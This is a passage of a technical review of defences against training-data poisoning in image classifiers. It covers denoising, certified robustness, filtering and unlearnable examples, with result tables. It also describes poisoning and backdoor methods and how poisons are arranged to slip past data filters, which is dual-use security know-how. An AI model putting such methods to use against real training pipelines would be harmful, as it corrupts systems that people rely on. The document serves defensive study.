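|---|---|
| No denoiser (noisy only) | 55.4% |
| 1 epoch | 66.1% |
| 5 epochs | 67.4% |
| 100 epochs | 68.1% |

After one epoch, the denoiser still left many visible artefacts, but the model lost only two points. Some of the improvement over noisy-only training comes from restarting the training schedule, which helps even without denoising. Lu and colleagues found that the denoised phase alone contributed nearly twice as much as the restart alone, and that combining them gave more than the sum of their separate gains.

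The order of the phases also matters. When Lu trained on a random, equal mix of noisy and denoised images, accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 55.4% from training on noisy images alone.

Lu concludes that a denoiser would have to be "unreasonably bad" to bring no benefit. That is reasonable for average accuracy when the denoiser's errors are accidental, as they are when it is undertrained. But an attacker could build a denoiser that restores almost every image well and makes its errors where they do the most damage. The noisy phase might undo the effects of these errors, since the model goes back to the original images, but nobody has tested this.

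Returning to the original images recovers useful detail lost in denoising, but it would also be a weakness if someone had poisoned those images. Suppose an attacker had hidden a faint pattern in some of the training images and the denoiser had removed it. The two-stage learner would train only on images without the pattern, but a curriculum learner would be exposed to it in the final phase of training, which uses the original images.

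### Follow-up work, and the missing adversary

Patil and Wang repeated the comparison between two-stage and noisy-only training with other learners, and found that denoising first helped much less. They trained three types of feature extractor on CIFAR-10 under six noise conditions and tested them on clean images. Noisy-only training averaged 42.7%. Adding Neighbor2Neighbor raised this by only 0.8 points, with individual cases ranging from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 7.0. This may be partly because Neighbor2Neighbor restored these tiny images poorly. A newer denoiser that restored them better raised the average by 3.7 points.

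The experiments also covered real noise, in 32,266 microscope images of single cells, and here the denoiser stayed in use during testing. Neighbor2Neighbor improved the classification of cell-cycle stages by 0.6 to 3.9 points, depending on the type of extractor. These gains are far below the 21 points in the most favourable DINOv2 comparison, so that figure does not reliably predict how much a denoiser will help elsewhere.

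Patil and Wang's own method is designed to remove the noise shortcut by giving each view a different noise pattern. It uses a downloaded denoiser to estimate the clean image once, then adds fresh random noise to each view. Before adding the noise, it rescales brightness so that the noise is about equally strong in dark and bright areas. On the cell images, SimCLR, a common type of extractor, scored 46.9% with noisy-only training, 47.3% with rescaling and denoising but no fresh noise, and 75.5% with the full method. Nearly all of the improvement came from varying the noise. Four different denoisers gave almost the same results, but none of them was malicious, and the method still builds every training image from a downloaded denoiser's output.

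Other recent methods avoid the denoiser. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train first on the coarse content of each image and later on the fine detail, and add noise to patches of the images. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes training an encoder to recover a pretrained model's features from corrupted images, without reconstructing the pixels. Distillation removes the denoiser as a target for attack, but the builder also has to trust the pretrained model.

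None of this work compares the four schemes under attack. *Ditch the Denoiser* contains no adversarial test in its main text or appendices. Lu describes one of the added experiments as "a more standard adversarial benchmark", but its inputs contain ordinary Gaussian noise that the model was not trained on. *Dithering Defense* (2026) studies adversarial attacks on DINOv2, but it uses the released model, not versions trained on noisy or denoised images.

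Results for random noise are weak evidence of how the denoiser would treat deliberate patterns, because Neighbor2Neighbor removes what differs unpredictably between neighbouring pixels and keeps what they have in common. If an attacker added a patch several pixels wide to some training images, the patch would appear in both of the smaller images, and the denoiser would learn to preserve it as part of the picture.

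## Cleaning poisoned images with a diffusion model, with a provable guarantee

Hong and colleagues use a downloaded diffusion model that, unlike Neighbor2Neighbor, has already learned what images look like. They add noise to every training image, remove it with one pass of the model, and train an ordinary classifier on the results. They also prove that clean-label poisoning cannot change the classifier's prediction on a given test image if the poisoning is small enough.

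The June 2025 revision of the paper has a new title, *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*. Its abstract limits the guarantee to alterations measured in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Like the old abstract, it reports that the defence reduced the success rates of seven attacks to 0–16% with a "negligible" loss of accuracy. The figures below come from the March 2024 version and only partly support that summary.

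### From noisy inputs to noisy training sets

Randomized smoothing was first used to protect test inputs. The classifier labels many copies of an input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and the method returns the most common label. If that label leads by a wide margin despite large random changes, no small change to the input can alter the result, even one chosen by an attacker.

Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, moved the idea to training data. There, an ensemble of classifiers trains on randomly flipped labels, and the margin of the vote determines how much label-flipping the ensemble can withstand. Hong and colleagues apply noise to the pixels instead:

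1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image.
2. Denoise every image with one pass of the diffusion model.
3. Train a classifier on the cleaned set and record its label for the test image.
4. Repeat this, for example 1,000 times, and return the label with the most votes.

The test image itself stays as it is. To certify the answer, one batch of models picks the leading label, and another gives a cautious lower estimate, p_A, of that label's share of the vote. If p_A is above one half, the certified radius is

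R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and R is about 0.32. If p_A is one half or less, the procedure gives no answer.

To see where the formula comes from, picture the whole training set as one point in a space with a dimension for every pixel value. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million dimensions. Poisoning moves the point some distance r. Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions, so the worst case depends only on the noise along the line of the move. Even if all the votes for the leading label came from noise pointing away from the attacker's move, its share after the move would be at least

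Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is smaller than R. In the example, poisoning of size 0.2 could reduce the leading label's share from 90% to 68% at worst, so the label would still have a majority.

The proof holds for any fixed procedure applied after the noise is added, so its validity doesn't depend on the denoiser. The denoiser is used to keep the classifiers accurate and in agreement, which keeps p_A high.

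Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers to measure certified accuracy. Each took 15 seconds to train on a data-centre graphics processor, for a total of 1.7 days. The classifiers' clean accuracy ranged from 92% to 58%, depending on the noise level. The same models can vote on every test image, so a builder trains them only once but has to run all of them on each new input.

### How small the certified radius is

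The attackers in the CIFAR-10 tests alter 500 images, in most cases by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel value. For one image, the largest such alteration has an L2 size of

√3,072 × 16/255 = 3.48

and for 500 images together it is √500 × 3.48, or about 78. That is more than 240 times the example radius of 0.32.

The gap is even wider when both distances are measured on the same scale. The figure of 3.48 assumes pixel values from 0 to 1, but the diffusion model uses values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. Carlini and colleagues halve their certified radii for this reason, while Hong and colleagues do not mention the conversion. On the 0-to-1 scale, the example radius is 0.16, and the attack is nearly 490 times as large. Hong and colleagues also define the distance between two datasets as the sum of the changes to the individual images, which would put the size of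 the attack at 1,740. The joint distance of 78 is the fairer comparison because the Gaussian argument needs only that distance.

Changing every value in a single CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level moves it a distance of 0.22, so a radius of 0.16 doesn't cover even this barely perceptible change to one image out of 50,000. Training more models helps only a little. If 10,000 models all agreed, p_A would be about 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence. The radius would then be 0.4 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 1.0, the strongest noise in the main tests. A single full-strength poison, at 3.48, is outside both. Certifying against all 500 poisons with p_A = 0.9 would require a σ of about 121, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart.

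Hong and colleagues acknowledge an "extremely large gap" between what they can certify and what attacks achieve. They point out that practical attacks on test inputs come within a few percentage points of the certified worst case. But attacks that poison training data fail even at sizes where the proof guarantees nothing. They suggest that either existing attacks are far from the strongest possible or a more careful proof could certify more. Both may be true, since the proof allows for a training procedure whose votes are arranged as badly as possible for the defender.

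The proof and the attack tests also concern different systems. The proof is about a vote among many models, each trained on its own noisy copy of the data. The tests use a single classifier trained on data that was cleaned once. This takes much less compute but has no certificate, so the test results are evidence about ordinary purification.

A certificate also cannot show that the data are clean, because the builder has only the poisoned dataset from which to calculate p_A. If a large poisoning attack succeeds, nearly all the models may vote for the attacker's label, and the procedure will certify it. The certificate then means only that other datasets close to the poisoned one would give the same wrong answer. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn of security risks from users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness, and a certified wrong answer would be an example.

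The guarantee does not cover false labels, because the method adds noise only to pixels. It also does not cover backdoor attacks, because the attacker alters the test image as well as the training data.

### What the denoiser learned from

The formula requires the procedure applied after the noise is added to be fixed independently of the poisoned data. If the denoiser were trained on those data, the attacker could change the procedure as well as its input, and R would no longer limit the damage. A downloaded model meets this condition as long as its training data were separate from the poisoned data and nobody has tampered with it.

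Hong and colleagues do not say what their model was trained on. They describe it as an off-the-shelf DDPM, a standard type of diffusion model, though one appendix caption calls it "stable diffusion", the name of a particular image generator. In earlier work on test inputs, Carlini and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 images with a 50-million-parameter model released by Nichol and Dhariwal, whose work Hong and colleagues also cite.

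If Hong and colleagues used the same model, it had been trained on CIFAR-10's training photographs, including clean originals of the images that the attackers altered. This would be compatible with the proof, but it would make the tests easier than real use. Diffusion models tend to reproduce their training examples, so the model would often restore the unpoisoned original. The hospital with only grainy scans could not download a model already trained on clean versions of them.

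*ECLIPSE* makes a similar criticism of two other diffusion-based cleaners. One requires the entire clean training set and the other requires a fifth of it, but someone facing poisoned data usually has neither. *ECLIPSE* uses a clean set less than 5% the size of the training set.

### Results for fine-tuned classifiers

Hong and colleagues ran each attack 100 times with different targets. The attackers could alter 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, or 250 of the 100,000 in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The paper gives the share of poison as 0.5–1%, but 250 images are only 0.25% of Tiny ImageNet. The limit of 16 brightness levels is twice the usual one, because attacks limited to 8 levels had little success. Unlike black-box attackers, white-box attackers know the architecture and weights of the victim's model. Neither kind designs the poison to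 get past the denoiser.

Three of the attacks, Poison Frogs, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, target transfer learning, in which the builder fine-tunes a pretrained network. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a ship classified as a dog. The attacker slightly alters some dog pictures so that the network's internal features for them lie close to its features for the ship. Fine-tuning then trains the network to label this region of feature space "dog", and the ship's features lie in the same region.

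This table gives the success rates of white-box attacks with an L2 limit on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Attack | No cleaning | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Convex Polytope | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Clean accuracy (range) | 93.5–93.7 | 93.2–93.3 | 91.7–92.6 | 84.8–87.5 | 77.0–79.9 |

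The weakest cleaning almost eliminates these attacks and lowers accuracy by less than one point. Black-box versions succeeded 2.5–10% of the time without cleaning and at most 2% with it. Two backdoor attacks, Label-consistent and Hidden Trigger, succeeded at most 7% of the time even without a defence, so they are not useful for testing defences.

Tiny ImageNet was harder to protect. At σ = 0.1, the success rate fell from 79% to 3% for white-box Poison Frogs and from 95% to 14.6% for Convex Polytope, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time. Hong and colleagues report that reducing Bullseye Polytope's success rate to 10–15% required a σ of 0.25. In the Poison Frogs runs, clean accuracy fell from 58.9% without cleaning to 53.3% at that noise level and 32.0% at σ = 1.0.

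### Results for classifiers trained from scratch

The two remaining attacks work when the builder trains a network from random weights. Witches' Brew alters the poisons so that their training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the network to mislabel the target. Every training step on the poisons then also moves the network towards that mistake. Sleeper Agent uses a similar method to plant a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the training images.

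Hong and colleagues tested both attacks with an L2 limit and with an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value (here at 16 levels). In this table for CIFAR-10, each cell gives the attack success rate with clean accuracy in brackets, in per cent:

| Attack | No cleaning | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew, L2, white-box | 71.0 (92.2) | 54.0 (86.4) | 10.0 (72.3) | 11.0 (46.7) |
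| Sleeper Agent, L2, white-box | 40.5 (92.4) | 66.5 (84.4) | 19.5 (71.8) | 13.0 (46.8) |
| Witches' Brew, L∞, white-box | 65.0 (92.3) | 9.0 (86.5) | 3.0 (71.9) | 9.0 (46.0) |
| Sleeper Agent, L∞, white-box | 35.0 (92.4) | 17.0 (86.1) | 8.0 (73.0) | 9.5 (47.0) |
| Witches' Brew, L2, black-box | 45.5 (90.1) | 28.0 (85.9) | 4.0 (75.5) | 7.0 (58.8) |
| Sleeper Agent, L2, black-box | 39.5 (90.0) | 44.5 (85.0) | 14.5 (75.1) | 9.5 (58.6) |
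| Witches' Brew, L∞, black-box | 33.5 (90.0) | 3.5 (85.8) | 2.5 (75.5) | 6.0 (58.8) |
| Sleeper Agent, L∞, black-box | 18.5 (90.0) | 11.5 (85.6) | 7.0 (75.5) | 8.0 (58.8) |

Cleaning reduces accuracy far more here than in transfer learning. At σ = 0.25 the classifiers lose 15 to 21 points, and at σ = 0.5 the white-box ones lose about half their accuracy. All the attacks fall within the abstract's 0–16% range only at σ = 0.5 or above, and a 45-point loss of accuracy is not negligible.

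Fine-tuned networks probably lose less accuracy because they learned most of their features before training on denoised images. A network trained from scratch learns everything from denoised images and is then tested on untouched ones. The two-stage DINOv2 models seem to have had a similar problem on ImageNet-100. Some of the accuracy loss may therefore come from this mismatch, and some from detail that the denoiser destroyed. Testing the same classifiers on denoised images would help separate the two causes, but Hong and colleagues do not report such a test.

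The success rates at high noise partly reflect ordinary mistakes. If a classifier with 47% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the other nine classes, it would put about 6% of images in the attacker's class by chance. At σ = 0.25 the same calculation gives about 3%. Witches' Brew with an L∞ limit is down to that level, but white-box Sleeper Agent, at 8% and 19.5%, is still above it.

Backdoors typically succeed about 90% of the time, so Hong and colleagues call one ineffective if it succeeds less than 19% of the time. But even that rate may be enough for an attacker who can submit many images with the trigger.

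### Attempts to recover the lost accuracy

One remedy that Hong and colleagues try is a warm start. They train the classifier on the tampered images for a few epochs without cleaning, and then continue on the denoised ones. They say the guarantee still holds because the training procedure hasn't changed, but the formula for R no longer applies. The weights at the start of the denoised phase now depend on poisoned images with no added noise, so the attacker can influence the result through those images.

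The warm start had little benefit in any case. Against Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent with an L∞ limit, it raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, and lowered accuracy by about 3 points at σ = 1.0.

The proof still holds if training starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a separate collection of photographs, provided the builder skips the warm start. In the Witches' Brew tests at σ = 0.25, starting from this network raised accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0% and reduced attack success from 3% to 0%. Much of the protection came from the pretrained network itself, which cut attack success from 65% to 14% without any denoising. Pretraining made almost no difference against Sleeper Agent. In the Bullseye Polytope tests, it lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 66.4% because the pretrained network replaced one that was already well suited to CIFAR-10.

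### When light cleaning helped the attacker

When the attacker had white-box knowledge and an L2 limit, cleaning at σ = 0.1 raised Sleeper Agent's success rate from 40.5% to 66.5%. The paper's summary of results omits this increase and reports the much lower rates at stronger settings.

The 26-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 runs, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is nearly four times its standard error. Ordinary misclassification cannot explain it either, because at 84.4% accuracy, such errors would put less than 2% of images in the attacker's class. The black-box increase, from 39.5% to 44.5%, is small enough to be due to chance.

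An L2 limit gives the attacker more freedom than an L∞ limit. Any change of up to 16 levels per value also fits within an L2 limit of 3.48, but an L2 attacker can instead concentrate the change in a few places, for example by moving 12 colour values from 0 to 255. Noise at σ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 13 brightness levels, which hides a change of a few levels but not one of 100. This could explain why light cleaning works much better against the L∞ attacks, though it doesn't explain why success would rise.

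One possibility is that light denoising removes fine detail from the clean images, so the classifier has less to learn from besides the poison. The implementation could also be the cause, since Hong and colleagues ran Sleeper Agent outside their main test framework and had to add their own L2 limits to many of the attacks. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The attack success rate also rose in some tests of black-box Bullseye Polytope. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 9.0% without cleaning, 33.3% at σ = 0.1 and 16.7% at σ = 0.5. The last two figures are weaker evidence because they may come from only a few runs, since 100 runs cannot produce exactly a third or a sixth. In a CIFAR-10 test with 8-level alterations and only 2,500 images for fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 8.0% to 17.5% at σ = 0.5, while accuracy fell from 67.7% to 53.8%.

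### Choosing the noise level

The best noise level depends on the attack, which the builder doesn't know. The builder can't measure attack success as easily as clean accuracy without knowing which images are poisoned or what the target is. A builder who tunes σ by accuracy alone will choose a low value. In the from-scratch tests, σ = 0.1 preserves about 85% accuracy, but white-box L2 attacks still succeed more than half the time.

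Hong and colleagues say their theory requires a σ of 0.25 but that 0.1 was enough in the transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10. The theory doesn't justify either value for 500 poisons, since the certified radius is hundreds of times too small at both. Both values are better treated as empirical settings, and they may not suit another dataset, as the results for Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet show.

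How easily noise hides a poison depends on the poison's pattern as well as its size. *ECLIPSE* reports that Gaussian noise quickly swamps patterns that vary from pixel to pixel but takes longer to swamp smooth ones that vary gradually across the image. Noise strong enough for a smooth pattern destroys useful detail in images where the poison is fine-grained. *ECLIPSE* therefore adds moderate noise, denoises, and then converts some images to greyscale at random and adds a little more noise to remove the remaining poison. It deals with poisons meant to lower accuracy on all test images, and its attackers alter the entire training set, so its settings may not carry over to the targeted attacks discussed here.

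The same trade-off appears when a denoiser cleans the inputs to an already trained system. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that strong noise stopped every attack tested but seriously reduced performance on clean images. Weak noise preserved performance but was much less effective when the attacker accounted for the denoiser.

### Comparison with single-stage defences

Hong and colleagues also compare denoising with defences that train directly on the poisoned images:

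- **Differentially private training** adds noise to the training gradients, so that no single example can affect the model much.
- **Adversarial training** teaches the model to classify altered images correctly.
- **Friendly noise** adds noise to each training image that the builder has calculated in advance to do little harm to accuracy, plus some weak random noise.
- **Run-off election** splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. The two leading labels then go into a second round.

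The attacks are white-box with an L∞ limit of 16 levels on CIFAR-10, and denoising uses σ = 0.1. Each cell gives attack success with clean accuracy in brackets, in per cent:

| Defence | Bullseye Polytope | Witches' Brew | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.0 (93.5) | 9.0 (86.5) | 17.0 (86.0) |
| Differentially private training | 7.0 (93.9) | 4.0 (76.0) | 5.0 (74.8) |
| Adversarial training | 96.0 (90.3) | 2.0 (66.5) | 6.0 (69.0) |
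| Friendly noise | 10.0 (90.2) | 8.0 (87.6) | 14.0 (87.4) |
| Run-off election | not tested | 10.0 (70.2) | 12.0 (68.6) |

According to both versions of the abstract, denoising reduces attack success the most and preserves the most accuracy. This is nearly right for Bullseye Polytope, where only private training has slightly higher accuracy. But against Sleeper Agent, denoising leaves the highest attack success rate of the five defences, and against Witches' Brew, only run-off election does worse.

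Private and adversarial training reduce the success of these last two attacks further but lose 10 to 20 points more accuracy than denoising. Friendly noise is the closest competitor for models trained from scratch. It gives slightly lower attack success and slightly higher accuracy than denoising against both attacks, though the differences in attack success are small enough to be due to chance.

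Adversarial training failed against Bullseye Polytope. Hong and colleagues suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so the training may not alter them much further. The defence was also weaker than the attack, because it altered its training images by at most 4 levels per pixel, while the attack altered the poisons by up to 16.

The comparison includes only L∞ attacks, which denoising handles best. At the same σ of 0.1, the L2 version of Witches' Brew succeeded 54% of the time and the L2 version of Sleeper Agent 66.5%. Hong and colleagues did not run the other defences against these versions, so it is unknown whether those defences would have done better.

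Run-off election also has a certificate, based on the number of poisoned images instead of the size of the alterations. Each image goes to only one of the 250 models, so a few poisoned images can change only a few votes, however heavily the attacker alters those images. But 500 poisoned images are enough to put two in every model's share of the data, so this certificate does not cover the tested attacks either.

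*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* offers a single-stage guarantee that requires no change to the model or the training algorithm. It covers altered labels and backdoors, which the denoising proof excludes. Training methods that certify a model against altered test inputs don't guarantee protection against poisoned training data. *How Robust Are Randomized Smoothing Based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* describes clean-label poison that reduces the average certified radius for a whole class, even when the victim uses methods such as training on images with added Gaussian noise.

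### Comparison with filtering

Hong and colleagues also test a filter called Deep kNN, which deletes images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. It found 431 of the 500 Bullseye Polytope poisons, but the 69 it missed still gave the attack a 25% success rate, compared with 0% after denoising.

Against Witches' Brew, the filter deleted only 31 poisons, along with 464 clean images. Attack success still fell to 3%, compared with 9% after denoising and 65% with no defence. Accuracy was 86.3%, about six points lower than with no defence. Deleting 495 of 50,000 images would not normally have such large effects, and the paper does not explain them.

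Filtering clearly outperformed denoising in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), which tested a backdoor in a system that interprets spoken commands. With 10% of the training recordings poisoned, denoising left an average attack success rate of 46.9% over ten runs. Filtering did almost as well as removing every poisoned recording. The researchers had calibrated both defences for this attack, so the result shows how well a filter can work when its builder knows what to look for.

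### How demanding the attacks are

Later work makes the good CIFAR-10 results less impressive. Branch and colleagues tested their own cleaner against three clean-label attacks, including Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew. With 1% of the data poisoned, the cleaner reduced the success of those two attacks to 0% and kept clean accuracy above 91%. But JPEG compression, which uses no trained denoiser, reduced attack success to between 0% and 1.78% in their tests.

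If saving the images as JPEGs disables a poison, a diffusion model's success against that poison is weak evidence that the model would stop a more robust one. Hong and colleagues describe current attacks as "weak" and say that researchers have studied clean-label poisoning in settings that favour the attacker. They recommend their defence as a baseline that stronger attacks should have to overcome.

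## Poison made to survive the cleaning step

Hong and colleagues tested poisons that were not designed to survive a denoiser. Other researchers have studied attackers who expect a cleaning step and choose the poison accordingly. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied such attacks against filters that delete suspicious examples. Later work on diffusion models has used weaker adaptive tests, and its results are less settled.

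### Planning around a filter

Koh and colleagues study classifiers with two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. Most are linear support vector machines, which multiply every feature (for email, how often each word occurs) by a weight and add up the results. The attacker adds up to three examples for every 100 clean ones, aiming to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary test data. The added examples can have any features and labels, so they are not clean-label poisons.

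The defender scores every example for how unusual it looks, deletes the worst-scoring 5% of each class, and trains on the rest. This turns the attacker's task into a constrained optimisation problem. Write P for the set of poisons, ε for their number as a share of the n clean examples, and F for the region of examples that the filter accepts:

choose P to maximise the test loss of θ

subject to: P has εn points, and all of them lie inside F

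where F comes from fitting the filter to the clean data plus P, and θ comes from training on the clean data plus P

The poisons P therefore change the trained model, which is the purpose of the attack, and also the filter F, because the defender has only the poisoned dataset to fit it to.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly at a realistic size, so Koh and colleagues use three approximations. Two of them first pick a bad model that still fits the clean training data fairly well, then look for acceptable poisons that would lead training towards it.

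They test five filters:

| Filter | Which examples it deletes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Those far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Those far from their class average, measured only along the line between the two class averages |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Those that lie far outside the few directions in which the data vary most |
| k-NN | Those far from their fifth-nearest neighbour |

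### Why poisons that lie close together look normal

Accidental errors happen independently, so they tend to be isolated. An attacker can coordinate the poisons, and three of the five filters are vulnerable to this. If six poisons sit in the same place, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the k-NN filter ranks them among the most normal points in the dataset. The loss filter is vulnerable because a model that fits one member of a tight group fits all of them, so fitting the group lowers the training loss more than fitting an isolated point would. The SVD filter has the same weakness as the PCA denoiser in the worked example, because enough points in an unusual direction make it one of the directions the method keeps.

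Koh and colleagues prove that bunching the poisons together need not make them less damaging. Suppose the accepted region for each class is fixed and has no dents or holes, and the defender trains a two-class support vector machine or a logistic regression. Then the attacker needs only two locations, one for each class, to produce any model that scattered poisons could produce, and needs no more poisons to do it. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can get past that check by adding a little random variation around each location.

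The L2 and slab filters are harder to shift because they depend on class averages. If poisons make up 3% of a class and lie at distance r from its clean average, they move the average by only 0.03r. The attacker treats the limits of these two filters as constraints and does as much damage as possible within them.

An attacker gains little from shifting the filter when poison is scarce. On the Enron spam dataset with 3% poison, an attacker who kept recalculating the accepted region gained only a few percentage points over one who assumed the filter would stay as it was on clean data. The difference was larger with 30% poison on a dataset of handwritten ones and sevens, where the attack raised the error by 1.1 points without recalculation and by 7.5 points with it.

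### Results against the five filters

The attacker doesn't know which filter the defender will use, so Koh and colleagues score each attack against whichever filter limits it most. With 3% poison, the strongest attacks gave these test errors:

| Dataset | Task | No poison | 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 12% | 29% |
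| Dogfish | Photographs of dogs or fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | Little change |

On Enron, adding 124 poisoned emails raised the number of misclassified test emails from about 30 to about 245 out of 1,035. The attack succeeded even though each filter deleted about 213 emails, more than the attacker had added. The digit dataset was much harder to attack, and earlier work had proved that the L2 and slab filters together protect it against small amounts of poison.

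Attacks that ignored part of the defence did much worse. One older method raised the error on Enron to only 10% because the loss filter caught its poisons. The version that also kept the poisons' loss low raised it to 24%.

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. When the defender made only one pass through the data, or used a different loss function than the attacker had assumed, the loss filter regained much of its effect, but the attacks still got past the other four filters. The defences are also fully automatic, and a person might notice a poisoned email because its word counts need not match any sentence anyone would write.

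Filtering was still better than training on everything. Without the L2 filter's limit on distance, an attacker can change a linear model by an arbitrary amount. Strong regularisation keeps the model's weights small, which limits the influence of any one example without a separate filtering stage. But when the defender used the L2 filter, stronger regularisation generally raised the test error under attack because it left the model less able to fit the poisons and the clean data at the same time.

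### Backdoors that are hard to learn

Filters for neural networks often rely on the assumption that the model learns poison unusually easily. Hou and colleagues found this assumption in many methods for removing backdoor poisons. Some delete the images whose loss falls fastest early in training. Others look for predictions that depend on one small patch of the image, or that stay the same when the defender disturbs the pixels or the network's weights.

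These signs are reliable for the simplest backdoors, which assign every image with the trigger to one class. A network can learn this rule from the trigger alone. In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger moves each image to the next class in a list, so the network must also recognise the object. In an untargeted backdoor, the poisoned images carry random wrong labels and there is no simple rule to learn. Hou and colleagues found that networks learned both of these backdoors more slowly than ordinary images.

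They tested five earlier filters and their own, FLARE, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. These are the results in per cent for BadNets, a backdoor with a visible patch as its trigger:

| Type of backdoor | Poisons caught by earlier filters | Attack success, no filter | Attack success after earlier filters | Attack success after FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to one class | 99–100 | 100 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.6 |
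| All to all | 0–20 | 83 | 62–78 | 0.8 |
| Untargeted | 0–9 | 93 | 91–93 | 0.6 |

Some filters did worse than deleting images at random. Against the all-to-all backdoor, one removed 10% of the clean images and only 0.04% of the poisons. None of the five filters removed more than 35% of the poisons in any all-to-all or untargeted attack on CIFAR-10.

FLARE looks for poisons in every layer of the network, because the layer that best separates them from clean images varies by attack. It takes the most abnormal value from each of the network's internal feature maps, groups the images by these values, and deletes the more tightly packed of the two main groups. This avoids the problem of slow learning, but it still relies on poisons resembling each other more than clean images do.

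To challenge that assumption, Hou and colleagues used an existing attack that adds correctly labelled images containing the trigger, which blurs the boundary between the two groups. FLARE still caught 92.1% of the poisons and wrongly deleted 1.05% of the clean images. Hou and colleagues do not say whether the remaining poisons, about 395 of 5,000, were enough to plant the backdoor. That may be too few, because in another test FLARE missed nearly a fifth of the poisons and the retrained model showed no more sign of the backdoor than a clean one. The attack was not optimised against FLARE's grouping method, so this test is weaker than the one Koh and colleagues gave their filters.

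### Altering every image

If an attacker alters the whole training set, as in *ECLIPSE*, a filter has no clean images to keep. The labels are correct and the changes are small, usually at most 8 brightness levels per pixel value. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples, because a classifier trained on them fails on ordinary images. Success is also measured differently here, by the trained model's accuracy on clean test images, so a high figure means the defence worked.

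Unlike the backdoors that evaded the earlier filters, these poisons are easier to learn than the real features. For example, every picture of a frog might carry a similar faint pattern, and every picture of a truck a different one. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* that networks often learn such shortcuts rather than the content of the image. The classifier then does well in training by relying on the patterns, and fails on test images that don't have them. Some of these poisons reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to around 10%, which is no better than guessing.

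*ECLIPSE* argues that enough Gaussian noise will absorb any such pattern. Like Nie and colleagues, it proves that the distributions of altered and clean images, p and q, grow more alike as both receive more noise. The difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, changes at the rate

−½ × (strength of the noise)² × (Fisher divergence between p and q)

The Fisher divergence compares the slopes of the two log-densities and is never negative, so the difference can only shrink.

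The proof does not establish how much noise is enough. At noise levels that leave the picture usable, the defence still depends on the denoiser failing to reproduce the pattern.

For CIFAR-10, *ECLIPSE* trains the denoiser on a small clean set of 2,000 images, plus four copies of each. It copies the images rather than cropping, rotating or blending them for variety, because those edits would change the distribution that the denoiser has to learn. The copying raised accuracy by only about one point on average, but by nearly five points against the two most persistent poisons.

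### What diffusion leaves behind

*ECLIPSE* tested each combination of its three steps (diffusion, greyscale for 40% of the images, and the final noise), which shows how much poison the diffusion model leaves behind. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for four of the eight poisons, and the average for all eight:

| Cleaning steps | EM | LSP | SEP | TAP | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
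| None | 17.6 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Diffusion only | 27.5 | 39.9 | 45.0 | 86.6 | 60.2 |
| Greyscale and noise, no diffusion | 78.8 | 80.1 | 14.7 | 83.3 | 70.5 |
| Diffusion and greyscale | 73.2 | 81.6 | 41.3 | 86.3 | 74.7 |
| Diffusion and noise | 61.3 | 68.7 | 84.1 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| All three | 82.8 | 84.6 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

EM and LSP are smooth patterns that mostly affect colour. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale of detail, while a smooth pattern concentrates its strength in a few coarse components, where it stands out above the noise. Natural images are also strongest in these components, so a denoiser is likely to keep them. A slight tint shared by all the frog images could look like natural variation, and Liu and Wei found that diffusion models largely preserve such variation. Converting some images to greyscale removes their tint directly. For EM, the greyscale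 and noise steps reach 78.8% without any diffusion model, and adding one gains only four points.

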